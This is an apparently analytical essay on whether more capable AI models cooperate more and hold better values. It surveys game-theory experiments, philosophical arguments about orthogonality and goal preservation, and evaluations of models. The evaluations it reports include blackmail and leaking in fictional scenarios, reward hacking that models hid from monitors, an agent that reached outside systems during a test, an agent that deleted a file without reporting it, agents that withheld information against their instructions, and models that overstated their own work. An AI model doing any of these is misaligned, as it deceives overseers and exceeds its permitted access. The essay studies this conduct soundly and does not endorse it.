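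The last round of a game is especially informative because a player that cooperates only to keep its partner cooperating has no reason to cooperate then. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on games that mostly lasted ten rounds, and told them the number of rounds in advance. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10, whereas people typically do so 10 to 20 percent of the time. With generous partners, de Melo and colleagues found a similar split. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round, and GPT-5.2 always defected.

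Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake. This is possible, and their written reasoning mentioned fairness even in the last round. But Affonso acknowledges that the models might not apply backward induction, and they could also be following a habit from training. If they do prefer to cooperate, instructions can apparently override that preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in about 70 percent of Affonso's trials but defected in Tewolde's one-off games when told to maximize its points.

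Such preferences may also be less stable than they seem. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number does not change its logic, yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that it changed how often models cooperated. The effect varied with the model and the prompt's language.

Affonso's results show no clear correlation between capability and cooperation. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its rate better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash. Both companies' models were becoming more capable, so differences in training seem a more likely cause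 than capability.

Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones cooperated more, at about 70 percent compared with 40 percent for the cheaper Haiku models. However, the more capable models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The Haiku models also played against other language models, some of which almost always defected, so part of the gap could come from Haiku having less cooperative partners.

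### Helping when it costs nothing

A selfish agent has no reason to withhold help if it loses nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by other copies. Agents could send information for free and still keep it. Every agent's instructions were to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

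Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and group performance was only 0.16, which could easily be chance in such a small sample. Groups of o3 completed 17 percent of the tasks that a perfectly cooperative group would have, while groups of the weaker o3-mini completed 50 percent.

Agents could perform poorly because they were incompetent or because they were unwilling to help, so Yadav and colleagues automated each side of the exchange in turn. When the system sent all the information agents requested, o3 reached 95 percent of the maximum. When the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15 percent. So o3 could do the work but often failed to share information. The weaker o3-mini did little better at answering requests, with 17 percent, so its higher overall score does not show that it was more helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99 percent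 when answering requests.

o3's withholding of information is better evidence of an uncooperative disposition than defection in a prisoner's dilemma, because withholding earned o3 nothing and went against its instructions. Still, withholding need not be one of o3's final goals, since training on competitive games or tasks done alone could have left it with a habit of guarding information. Yadav and colleagues found that a small payment for sharing helped the models that had been withholding information.

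### Large groups and selection

Competition can make cooperation more or less common, depending on whether games are repeated. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to whichever models earned the most. In one-off games, this removed the more cooperative models. In repeated games, the share of the possible gain that models obtained rose from 59 to 99 percent, because models that cooperated with the right partners earned more.

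Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, got a worse result in large groups. They asked models to write either selfish or public-spirited strategies, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy more successful users' strategies. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and everyone did poorly. The games lasted 20 rounds, but players could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones, so they couldn't punish a defector without also hurting cooperators.

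More reasoning can help some groups. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could propose and vote on laws. Self-government helped them survive when fish were plentiful but failed when there were too few to support everyone. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, and then voted them down. Extended reasoning made this failure less severe. Some agents also sacrificed themselves, which a purely selfish agent would not do, but the experimenters could make this more or less likely.

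## Whether reflection moves capable agents toward particular values

Knowledge and cooperation are useful to agents with many different final goals, but an agent that reflects on its final goals might decide to change them. If more intelligent agents think better, they might also end up with better values.

That hope combines three claims, each stronger than the last: more capable agents revise their values more, their revisions go in the same direction, and that direction is morally good. If only the first is true, a very capable agent's values have probably changed a lot, but nobody can say in what direction. If the second is also true, capability helps predict an agent's values, but those values could still be terrible.

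### Why a capable agent might change its values

Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that values tend to change as intelligence increases, but do not all converge on the same point. The name refers to a slanted line between the right angle of orthogonality and a diagonal, which stands for intelligence completely determining an agent's goals. Taylor doubts that minds divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same.

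One of Taylor's arguments is that an agent's goals refer to things it thinks exist, and a more intelligent agent will often change its mind about what exists. Suppose an AI's only goal is to protect living things, and it then learns about viruses. It has to decide whether viruses count as alive, and its original goal doesn't specify the answer. Taylor suspects that paperclips make most sense as a goal at roughly human intelligence, and that a mind with a much deeper understanding of physics would find them a less natural category. Researchers have looked for a general way to translate goals from old concepts into new ones, but she finds none of their solutions satisfactory.

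But most translations may be easy. An engineer who wanted to build a bridge could learn relativity and still want the same bridge, because the new theory agrees with the old one about nearly everything relevant to bridges. Changes in concepts might alter what an agent wants only in borderline cases, such as viruses.

Taylor also argues that intelligent agents notice more symmetries, meaning cases they have treated differently that turn out to be alike. For example, someone who thinks survival requires keeping the same atoms might stop caring which atoms they have after learning that atoms of the same kind are indistinguishable. She observes that people who have thought more about such arguments are more likely to accept them, but people who like the conclusions may also be more likely to keep thinking about them. Noticing a symmetry also changes the values only of an agent that wants to treat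 like cases alike, so a paperclip maximizer could notice that staples are much like paperclips and still not want staples.

Intelligence might also make values more consistent. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a cent each time to swap a drink for one it prefers. A trader could keep offering it swaps until it had no money left. A clever agent has a reason to fix this, though perhaps a weak one. Bostrom notes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping them if it doesn't expect to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. Consistency also barely limits what an agent values, since the agent could fix the problem by ranking any of the three drinks first.

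Taylor's formal model is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them as it computes. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. The algorithm could settle on many different probabilities for these, but it keeps adjusting them to fit its other beliefs. Taylor thinks values are similar, in that reasoning doesn't force an agent to adopt one particular set, but further thought still changes the values it has. This is plausible for an agent that treats its values as open questions, but less so for one whose goal is a fixed formula.

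To quantify her thesis, Taylor guesses that values are only 3 degrees from the diagonal, meaning that intelligence almost determines them, but she admits that it's unclear what question she is answering. One commenter pointed out that if superintelligences can still have different values, and people would be happy with only some of these, aligning AI is just as important as before.

### Why it might protect them

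An agent also has a reason to keep its final goals. An AI that wants paperclips will probably bring about more of them if it keeps wanting them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, since a good planner changes its instrumental goals whenever it learns something useful. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognizing instrumental reasons, so this argument implies that they will revise their final goals less, the opposite of what Taylor expects.

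Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might change its goals to earn others' trust, for example by coming to value keeping its promises. It might also change them because others reward or punish it for the goals it has. It might have goals about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. Finally, it might drop part of a complicated goal if storing that part used more resources than it was likely to be worth. These exceptions don't consistently make an agent's values better or worse. An agent that wishes to become compassionate is probably fairly decent already, and an agent under a tyrant's control would have a reason to adopt whatever goals the tyrant liked.

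The argument works best for an agent that knows exactly what it wants. People often don't, and Bostrom suggests that this may be why they seem happy to let their values drift. People also sometimes change their values on purpose. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love it for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. An AI that picked up a jumble of goals from human text might similarly revise them a great deal while working out what it wanted, then protect the goals it settled on.

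Taylor's argument about concepts is compatible with goal-content integrity, because even an AI with one clear goal would have to decide what that goal meant when its concepts changed. Her argument about symmetries is harder to reconcile with goal-content integrity, because a paperclip maximizer that started to value staples would make fewer paperclips. The claim that capable agents revise their values more is therefore fairly plausible for agents with vague or conflicting values, but much less plausible for single-minded ones.

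### Whether intelligence includes reflecting on goals

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for an AI catastrophe relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". People who predict that a superintelligence would escape human control mean general intelligence, like the human kind but greater. The orthogonality thesis uses Bostrom's narrower meaning, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence.

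An adult who plays chess with a child can decide that an enjoyable game matters more than winning. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a superintelligent Go player could conclude that killing everyone would improve its chances, but could never ask whether winning was worth it or conclude that some things matter more than Go. A defender of orthogonality could reply that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, would not do so, would never revise them, or would revise them but fail to act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon answer that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

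The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but would rarely revise them. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will almost always keep its current goal. Häggström's exception is a case where a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer switches to preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then change its final goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

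Häggström agrees that a Go-playing superintelligence could consider whether killing all humans was bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing them isn't bad, and a more intelligent agent should be less likely to believe otherwise. He sees people's flexibility about goals as a sign that they are confused about what they want, not that they are especially intelligent. He concedes that his defense is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal like making paperclips. That would be false if moral truths could move any sufficiently intelligent mind.

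This dispute is partly about definitions. If intelligence includes skill at reflecting on goals, then more intelligent agents are better at reflecting on goals by definition. Someone could go further and count reflection as skillful only if it led to humane goals. Suppose a test gives 10 points for planning and 10 for humane goals, and four agents cover every combination of full marks and zero. Planning and goals are uncorrelated among these agents, but the total score has a correlation of 0.71 with goals because goals make up half of it. That correlation is no reason to worry less about the agent with perfect planning and no humane goals.

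Müller and Cannon's definition of intelligence includes the ability to reflect but not good values, so it leaves open what an agent would conclude. Bostrom's narrower definition leaves out reflection, so even a correlation between intelligence and reflection has to come from facts about agents.

### The pull toward simple goals

Richard Ngo has set out an argument that intelligent agents would revise their goals in the same direction, toward simplicity. He offered it as a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's thinking and did not claim to endorse it. It starts from the premise that intelligence depends on finding patterns, which let a mind store information compactly. For example, an astronomer who knows the law of gravity doesn't need a table of every planet's past positions. If an AI represents its goals much as it represents everything else, the pressure that simplifies its theories should also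 simplify its goals.

Ngo suggests that the simplest goals are those an agent can score by adding up many small, separate pieces over a large region. One such goal is to make as many copies of a certain molecule as possible. Restricting the goal to one room would make it more complicated, because the AI would need a definition of a room. Very intelligent AIs might therefore drift toward filling the universe with some tiny pattern that means nothing to people. Ngo, following Yudkowsky, calls such AIs "squiggle maximizers".

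Training might not prevent this. An AI that wanted to avoid correction would behave well whatever its goals were, so its goals could become simpler without changing its behavior. Ngo compares the process to utilitarian philosophy. Some utilitarians value honesty and kindness only as ways to increase total pleasure, and the most extreme would like to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He believes that sympathy for this kind of utilitarianism is strongly correlated with intelligence, and finds that somewhat worrying.

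Shortening a belief differs from shortening a goal, which weakens the argument. A shorter theory of gravity can predict the same orbits, but a shorter goal is usually a different goal, and goal-content integrity gives an agent a reason to keep the original. When a commenter raised a similar objection, Ngo replied that beliefs and goals are hard to separate, since wanting something is often much like believing deeply that it would be good. His claim was about which agents are likely, so he could accept that a superintelligence with complicated goals is possible. Bostrom's point about storage also favors simpler goals, but an AI with a data center's worth of memory would free up almost no space by deleting a preference for music.

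Another commenter argued that goals seem to grow more complex with intelligence. A dog's goals are more complex than a single-celled organism's, and a person's are more complex than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people could not understand. An intelligent mind may describe each thing more compactly, but it also thinks about more things. If it halved the length of each description and came to care about ten times as many things, the full description of its goals would be five times as long.

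This comparison between animals can't show what would happen to an AI, because the animals differ in much more than intelligence and evolution shaped all of them. But it gives at least as much reason to expect complex goals as the history of utilitarianism gives to expect simple ones. One participant in the discussion guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny patterns, and thought this estimate was probably within a factor of 10 or 100 of the truth.

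Even if goals became simpler, they might not become the same, because there are countless simple patterns. Häggström, drawing on a suggestion from Armstrong, describes the possibilities by how many end points an agent's goals could have. Nearly any goal could be an end point if orthogonality is right, but there is only one if a single morality moves every intelligent mind. There could also be an intermediate number, in which case developers would need to find out which end points were good and start an AI close enough to one of them. Selection could also move goals toward valuing intelligence.

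### The case from moral realism

Socrates argued that nobody knowingly does wrong, and some people expect superintelligence to be good for a similar reason. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a few brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far, a view he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". His main reason is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, for example by widening their empathy and helping to end slavery.

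If education makes people morally better, much of the effect may come from informing people who already cared about others. A child who learns that stealing hurts the victim may stop stealing, but a psychopath could learn the same fact and not be moved by it. Schools also teach moral norms deliberately, so people get some of their skills and norms from the same source. Aaronson's best reply is that a paperclip maximizer would have to master moral philosophy to fool people, yet never use it to question its own goal. He considers this possible but not trivial. It could happen through goal-content integrity, an agent's incentive to keep its current goals from changing, at least if the AI's goal was clear and stable before it started reading philosophy.

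Some moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are objectively true, argue that any sufficiently intelligent mind would have to discover the moral truth and act on it, so a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could not exist. One blogger sympathetic to this view argues that such a mind would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, much as Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays would start to care if he were fully rational. The blogger gives moral realism an 85 percent chance of being true, but still considers the orthogonality thesis about as likely as not.

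*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* makes the other argument, which is about probability. It reasons that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that moral beliefs constrain final goals, so superintelligent agents are very likely to be moral. The essay targets Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on goals. Despite its title, it does not claim to refute the weaker thesis that some possible agent maximizes paperclips.

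A commenter objected that each step of the essay's argument describes only a tendency, so "very likely" doesn't follow. Some arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose intelligence has a correlation of 0.5 with true moral beliefs, true moral beliefs have a correlation of 0.5 with good goals, and nothing else connects intelligence to goals. The correlation between intelligence and good goals is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If both have a bell-shaped distribution, an agent of above-average intelligence has a 58 percent chance of having above-average goals. The correlation would be real but too weak to be a good reason to trust a superintelligence.

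Häggström notes that the realist argument requires that objective moral truths exist, that intelligent agents can discover them, and that knowing them is enough to make an agent act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it is true but doesn't rule it out.

A perfectly moral AI would not necessarily be good for people either. If the moral truth were that only pleasure matters, an AI that acted on it might turn everyone into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom has discussed a compromise in which the accessible universe becomes hedonium except for a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for humans and animals.

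### Knowing what is right and caring about it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung examines the step from moral knowledge to good behavior. A superintelligence might be better than any human at saying what it ought to do, and at writing ethics papers, without wanting to do what it ought to. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence and final goals, so it allows intelligence and moral reasoning to go together.

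Moral internalism seems to link reflection to motivation, since its strongest version holds that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialize in the nature of morality, about 65 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

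Even strong internalism doesn't help much, as Dung shows with the example of an amoralist, someone who can discuss ethics expertly but feels no urge to act on it. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist but deny that an amoralist's statements express sincere moral judgments. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude that it had not really judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

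This is a convincing reply to the claim that a superintelligence must be moral. It is less effective against the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If he is right, systems that become highly intelligent would usually acquire moral abilities along the way. Dung answers that these abilities would still not supply motivation. But if responding to moral considerations includes caring about them, Railton has described a way for intelligence and good values to develop together, even though each could exist without the other.

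Dung's evidence against such a link comes from reinforcement learning. Developers can train a system to maximize almost any reward, including the score in a video game, and some systems have become very good at collecting points by moving in circles instead of playing properly. This suggests that skill doesn't require a sensible goal. However, the skill involved is narrow, and Dung leaves open whether developers could use any reward to train a system that handled a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only certain rewards worked, broad competence would put some constraint on goals, though not necessarily a moral one.

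### Evidence from people

If reflection improves values, more intelligent people should have better values on average. There are certainly exceptions. Armstrong opens his paper with a list of scientists that includes Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners. Aaronson, by contrast, thinks most Nazi professors were second-rate, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as rare exceptions, and that the Allies won the Second World War partly because their better values attracted more intelligent people. But many of the Allied scientists he names were Jewish and could hardly have worked for Germany whatever their values. Aaronson also hand-picked his examples, as Armstrong did.

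A reader of *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* looked for broader evidence using PersonalityMap, a website that uses an AI model to predict correlations between survey answers. The reader found no meaningful positive correlation between scores on the ACT, an American college admissions test, and agreement with statements about doing good. This is weak evidence because the correlations are predictions and people may describe their own morality inaccurately.

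Research on gifted children is also inconclusive. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a systematic review, found 11 studies relevant to general intelligence and moral development. Several indicated that moral development draws on cognitive abilities, such as anticipating the consequences of an action, but a recent study found no correlation between moral development and intelligence. Moral development also includes motivation, and a child may reason well about dilemmas but lack that motivation.

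The most informative study, *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023), analyzed opinions on 35 moral issues, such as abortion and censorship, from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. It used ratings of how well arguments about harm, fairness and liberty justify supporting each policy compared with opposing it. For example, the ratings favored keeping books about homosexuality in libraries, and support for removing them fell from 40 percent in 1974 to 14 percent in 2018.

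People who scored higher on a test of verbal ability were more likely to agree with whichever side these arguments favored. Across the 35 policies, the correlation between the strength of the arguments and the effect of ability was 0.85. This figure compares policies, so it doesn't show that ability predicts an individual's opinions that accurately. But people with higher ability tended to differ from others in a consistent direction, and the whole population's opinions moved in the same direction over time.

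The pattern was strongest among liberals, who tend to care mainly about harm, fairness and liberty, and weaker among conservatives, who also care about loyalty, authority and purity. Eriksson and colleagues think ability helps people understand which policies fit the values they already have. That would explain why the views of more able people lean in the same direction, even if intelligence doesn't tend to create good values.

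More intelligent people may even have weaker moral intuitions. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* describes research on six moral intuitions, including care, equality, loyalty and purity. In a cross-national study, *The amoral atheist?*, people who thought more analytically put less weight on the group of intuitions that includes loyalty, authority and purity. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much one values loyalty and respect for authority. People who agree less strongly with moral statements also don't necessarily behave worse.

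People readily assume that intelligence makes machines moral. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, reports nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. In two of them, participants rated an AI and then read about a breakthrough that had rapidly made it either more intelligent or more moral. Those who read that it had become more intelligent also rated it as more moral than before. The intuition that a highly intelligent AI would be good is therefore weak evidence that it would be.

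Even a strong correlation in people might not extend to AI. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical in structure. Almost everyone feels pain, depends on other people in childhood and has some capacity for sympathy. People who reflect on their values therefore begin with much in common and draw on arguments and examples from overlapping cultures. Reflection could lead many of them toward wider sympathy without having that effect on other kinds of minds. Language models share much of human culture but not human biology, so the evidence from people may partly apply to them.

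## What measurements of AI models show

Researchers can test AI models directly instead of extrapolating from people. They have found correlations between capability and good behavior that range from almost perfectly negative to strongly positive, depending on the behavior and models they tested.

### Blackmail, leaks and jailbreaks

Wang and colleagues measured each model's capability by its average score on MMLU, an exam that covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They then had each model make 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information.

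Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones tended to behave worse. The rank correlation between capability and avoiding this misconduct was −0.44. If both traits had a bell-shaped distribution, a model with above-median capability would have a 35 percent chance of above-median behavior. Some models went against the trend. o3-mini, one of the best at GPQA, misbehaved in 1 percent of its decisions, while the weaker Mistral-Large did so in 85 percent.

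Wang and colleagues then added 19 models, and the correlation shrank to −0.16, which would raise the 35 percent to 45 percent. Among the added models alone, the correlation was +0.07. It was +0.54 in the first batch of six and +0.01 in the second batch of 13.

It is unclear why the added models were different. The mix of developers doesn't seem to be the reason, because samples from the larger set that matched the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17. Newer training methods might have weakened the link, but the data don't establish this. The original correlation of −0.44 could also have been partly luck. Even if capability were unrelated to this kind of misconduct, about one in 20 random samples of 21 models would have a correlation at least that far from zero. The 95 percent interval for the change between the two sets runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so there may have been no real change.

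Smaller samples are even less reliable. Early in the project, a sample of seven models seemed to show a trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many claims about trends in AI behavior rest on samples this small.

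The result also depended on the kind of misconduct. Another test gave the models forbidden requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Capability correlated with resisting these at +0.08 among the original 21 models and +0.34 among the larger set of 41. In the larger set, more capable models were somewhat better at resisting jailbreaks but no better at avoiding blackmail and leaks.

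A model's developer seemed to matter more than its capability. Wang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for roughly 34 percent of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking ranks and 57 percent in the jailbreak ranks. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and rank averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaking and +0.26 for jailbreaks. These figures come from only a few models per developer, and exams like MMLU may not measure the skills a model most needs to act as an agent.

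### Cheating in security tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The models had to hack a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters, while following certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it breaks those rules or is outside the scope of the task. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

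The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating attempts by all five models over 475 runs. The rates were 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's models had lower rates, at 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI saw no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall with capability and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, strongly influence cheating. This conclusion has some support, since OpenAI's models cheated in about 12.7 percent of runs on average and Anthropic's in about 8.5 percent. If each run were an independent trial, a gap that large would hardly ever arise by chance, whereas the differences among models from the same company easily could. But the runs probably weren't fully independent,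 because the same tasks can lead different models to cheat. AISI also tested only five models from two companies, so it could have missed a fairly strong correlation between cheating and capability.

These rates count only the attempts that an automated monitor detected, and AISI treats them as lower bounds. A flat trend is hard to interpret because more capable models might be better at hiding what they do. If one model cheated in 10 percent of runs and the monitor caught 90 percent of its attempts, the measured rate would be 9 percent. The measured rate would be the same for a model that cheated in 18 percent of runs if the monitor caught only half of its attempts.

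Asking the models didn't solve this problem, because they didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal it either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87 percent of its cheating, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of it in 40 percent of cases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, describes more open cheating, in which agents sometimes refer to an instruction not to cheat and then do it anyway.

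The models may not always treat what they do as cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. In a result quoted by MIRI, the model wrote out a rationale in 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes, often treating the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. The cheating rate therefore combines two different faults, since it rises both when a model misunderstands the rules and when it understands but disregards them.

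Cheating can become more dangerous as models grow more capable, even if its rate stays constant. A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible, and a model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems. A weaker model with the same tendency to cheat might not have found this method.

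### How far the developer explains cheating

The security company Gray Swan has tested a wider range of models. The reward hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives cheating rates for models across this range.

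| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

A model's developer is a good guide to whether it cheats more than other models, but not to how much more. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the developer matters a great deal, but Google's models alone cover most of the range. Among the eight models in the table from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developer accounts for 41 percent of the variance in cheating rates. Sorting these models at random into three groups of the same sizes would account for 29 percent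 on average. The developer's share rises to 78 percent if one compares ranks instead of rates, because Gemini 3.8 Flash's extreme score then has less influence.

Much of the remaining spread is between older and newer models. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated at rates between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, all far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and which tend to be less capable than the best closed models, had rates between 16.6 and 44.1 percent. This looks like a correlation between capability and honest work, but it could equally come from developers learning to discourage reward hacking while they also learned to build better models.

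The rates are also imprecise. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's or Gemini 4 Neon's. A low rate of cheating also does not mean a model is safer in other ways. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

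### Truthfulness in older models

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on two tests across 63 base models, which are trained only to predict text. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage, and Amin uses it as a measure of reasoning. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids repeating popular misconceptions. Among the eight models of the Pythia family, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, the correlation between the two scores was −0.989. The correlation was positive among larger models, and was +0.72 across 34 leading models from 10 labs.

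Pooling families of models that differ in other ways seems unlikely to fully explain this change of sign. The negative correlation appears within a single family, and when Amin subtracted each family's average from the scores of models in the positive group, the correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.82. Differences between labs could still have inflated the figure for the 34 leading models.

The way Amin divides the models is a bigger worry. The size at which the correlation changes sign varies by a factor of about 60 between families, and some families contain only three or four models, so random variation could easily look like a change of sign. Amin also seems to assign models to the negative or positive group partly by whether the two scores rise together from one model size to the next. If so, the method itself helps produce a positive correlation in the positive group.

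Many of these models are several years old, and newer families don't always follow the pattern. Qwen3 and Phi had a positive relation at every size tested, which Amin attributes to more carefully selected training data. A high score also doesn't show that a model values honesty or that it wouldn't lie if lying were useful. A small model might avoid a popular misconception because it has never learned it, and a larger one because it has learned that it's false.

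### Working out what a user wants

The clearest positive correlation comes from a test of whether models can find out what their users want. In Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, a simulated user started with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", when the real task was to buy a particular toy excavator. The assistant could ask questions before it started work. Dai and colleagues checked whether it ranked the right task first among 15 possibilities. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions by an agent that cannot see everything relevant, which in this case was the user's real aim.)

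Capability accounted for 43 percent of the differences between 14 models on professional work and 50 percent on computer tasks. These correspond to correlations of about 0.66 and 0.71, far stronger than any that Wang and colleagues found for misconduct. On shopping tasks, the models were about equally capable, but their average ranking of the right task varied from 0.28 to 0.81, where 1 is best. Models that did well in one of the three areas also tended to do well in the others, even after Dai and colleagues adjusted for capability.

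This matters for safety because an AI that misunderstands its instructions can do harm without bad intentions. But the test measures a skill, and more capable models unsurprisingly do better on it.

Part of the result may still reflect a disposition. GPT-5.4 usually started work after one or two exchanges in all three areas, while Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine. When Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of people questioning the same users, the median model's success rate almost doubled, from about 25 to 49.5 percent. The models could work out the answer from a good conversation but didn't hold one themselves. Training can change this, as reinforcement learning cut how often Qwen3.5-9B was confidently wrong from 53 to 19 percent of cases.

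### Disagreement about the overall trend

People who have studied the same generation of models disagree about whether they are well aligned. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 post on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote that "as models become more capable, they are also more aligned" by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications. He presented this as intuition, and his graphs contain no data. He also thought alignment was improving too slowly to match the higher stakes that come with greater capability, and he listed dishonesty and reward hacking among the unsolved problems.

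A month later, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that AI systems seemed "pretty misaligned" in ordinary use. He found that they exaggerated what they had accomplished, played down problems, and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. A reader of Redwood's blog asked how he could distinguish misalignment from incompetence, since a model might be unable to judge its own work. If that is why models misreport their work, the problem should fade as they improve, but if training has rewarded them for looking successful, it could get worse.

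Both men could be right. Greenblatt saw these problems mostly on larger and harder tasks, and people give such tasks to the most capable models. Suppose an older model misreports its work on 4 percent of easy tasks and 30 percent of hard ones, and a newer model on 2 and 20 percent. If 10 percent of the older model's tasks are hard and 60 percent of the newer one's are, the older model misreports its work on 6.6 percent of its tasks and the newer one on 12.8 percent. Everyday users would then see more misreporting from the newer model, even though it would misreport less than the older one if both were tested on the same tasks.

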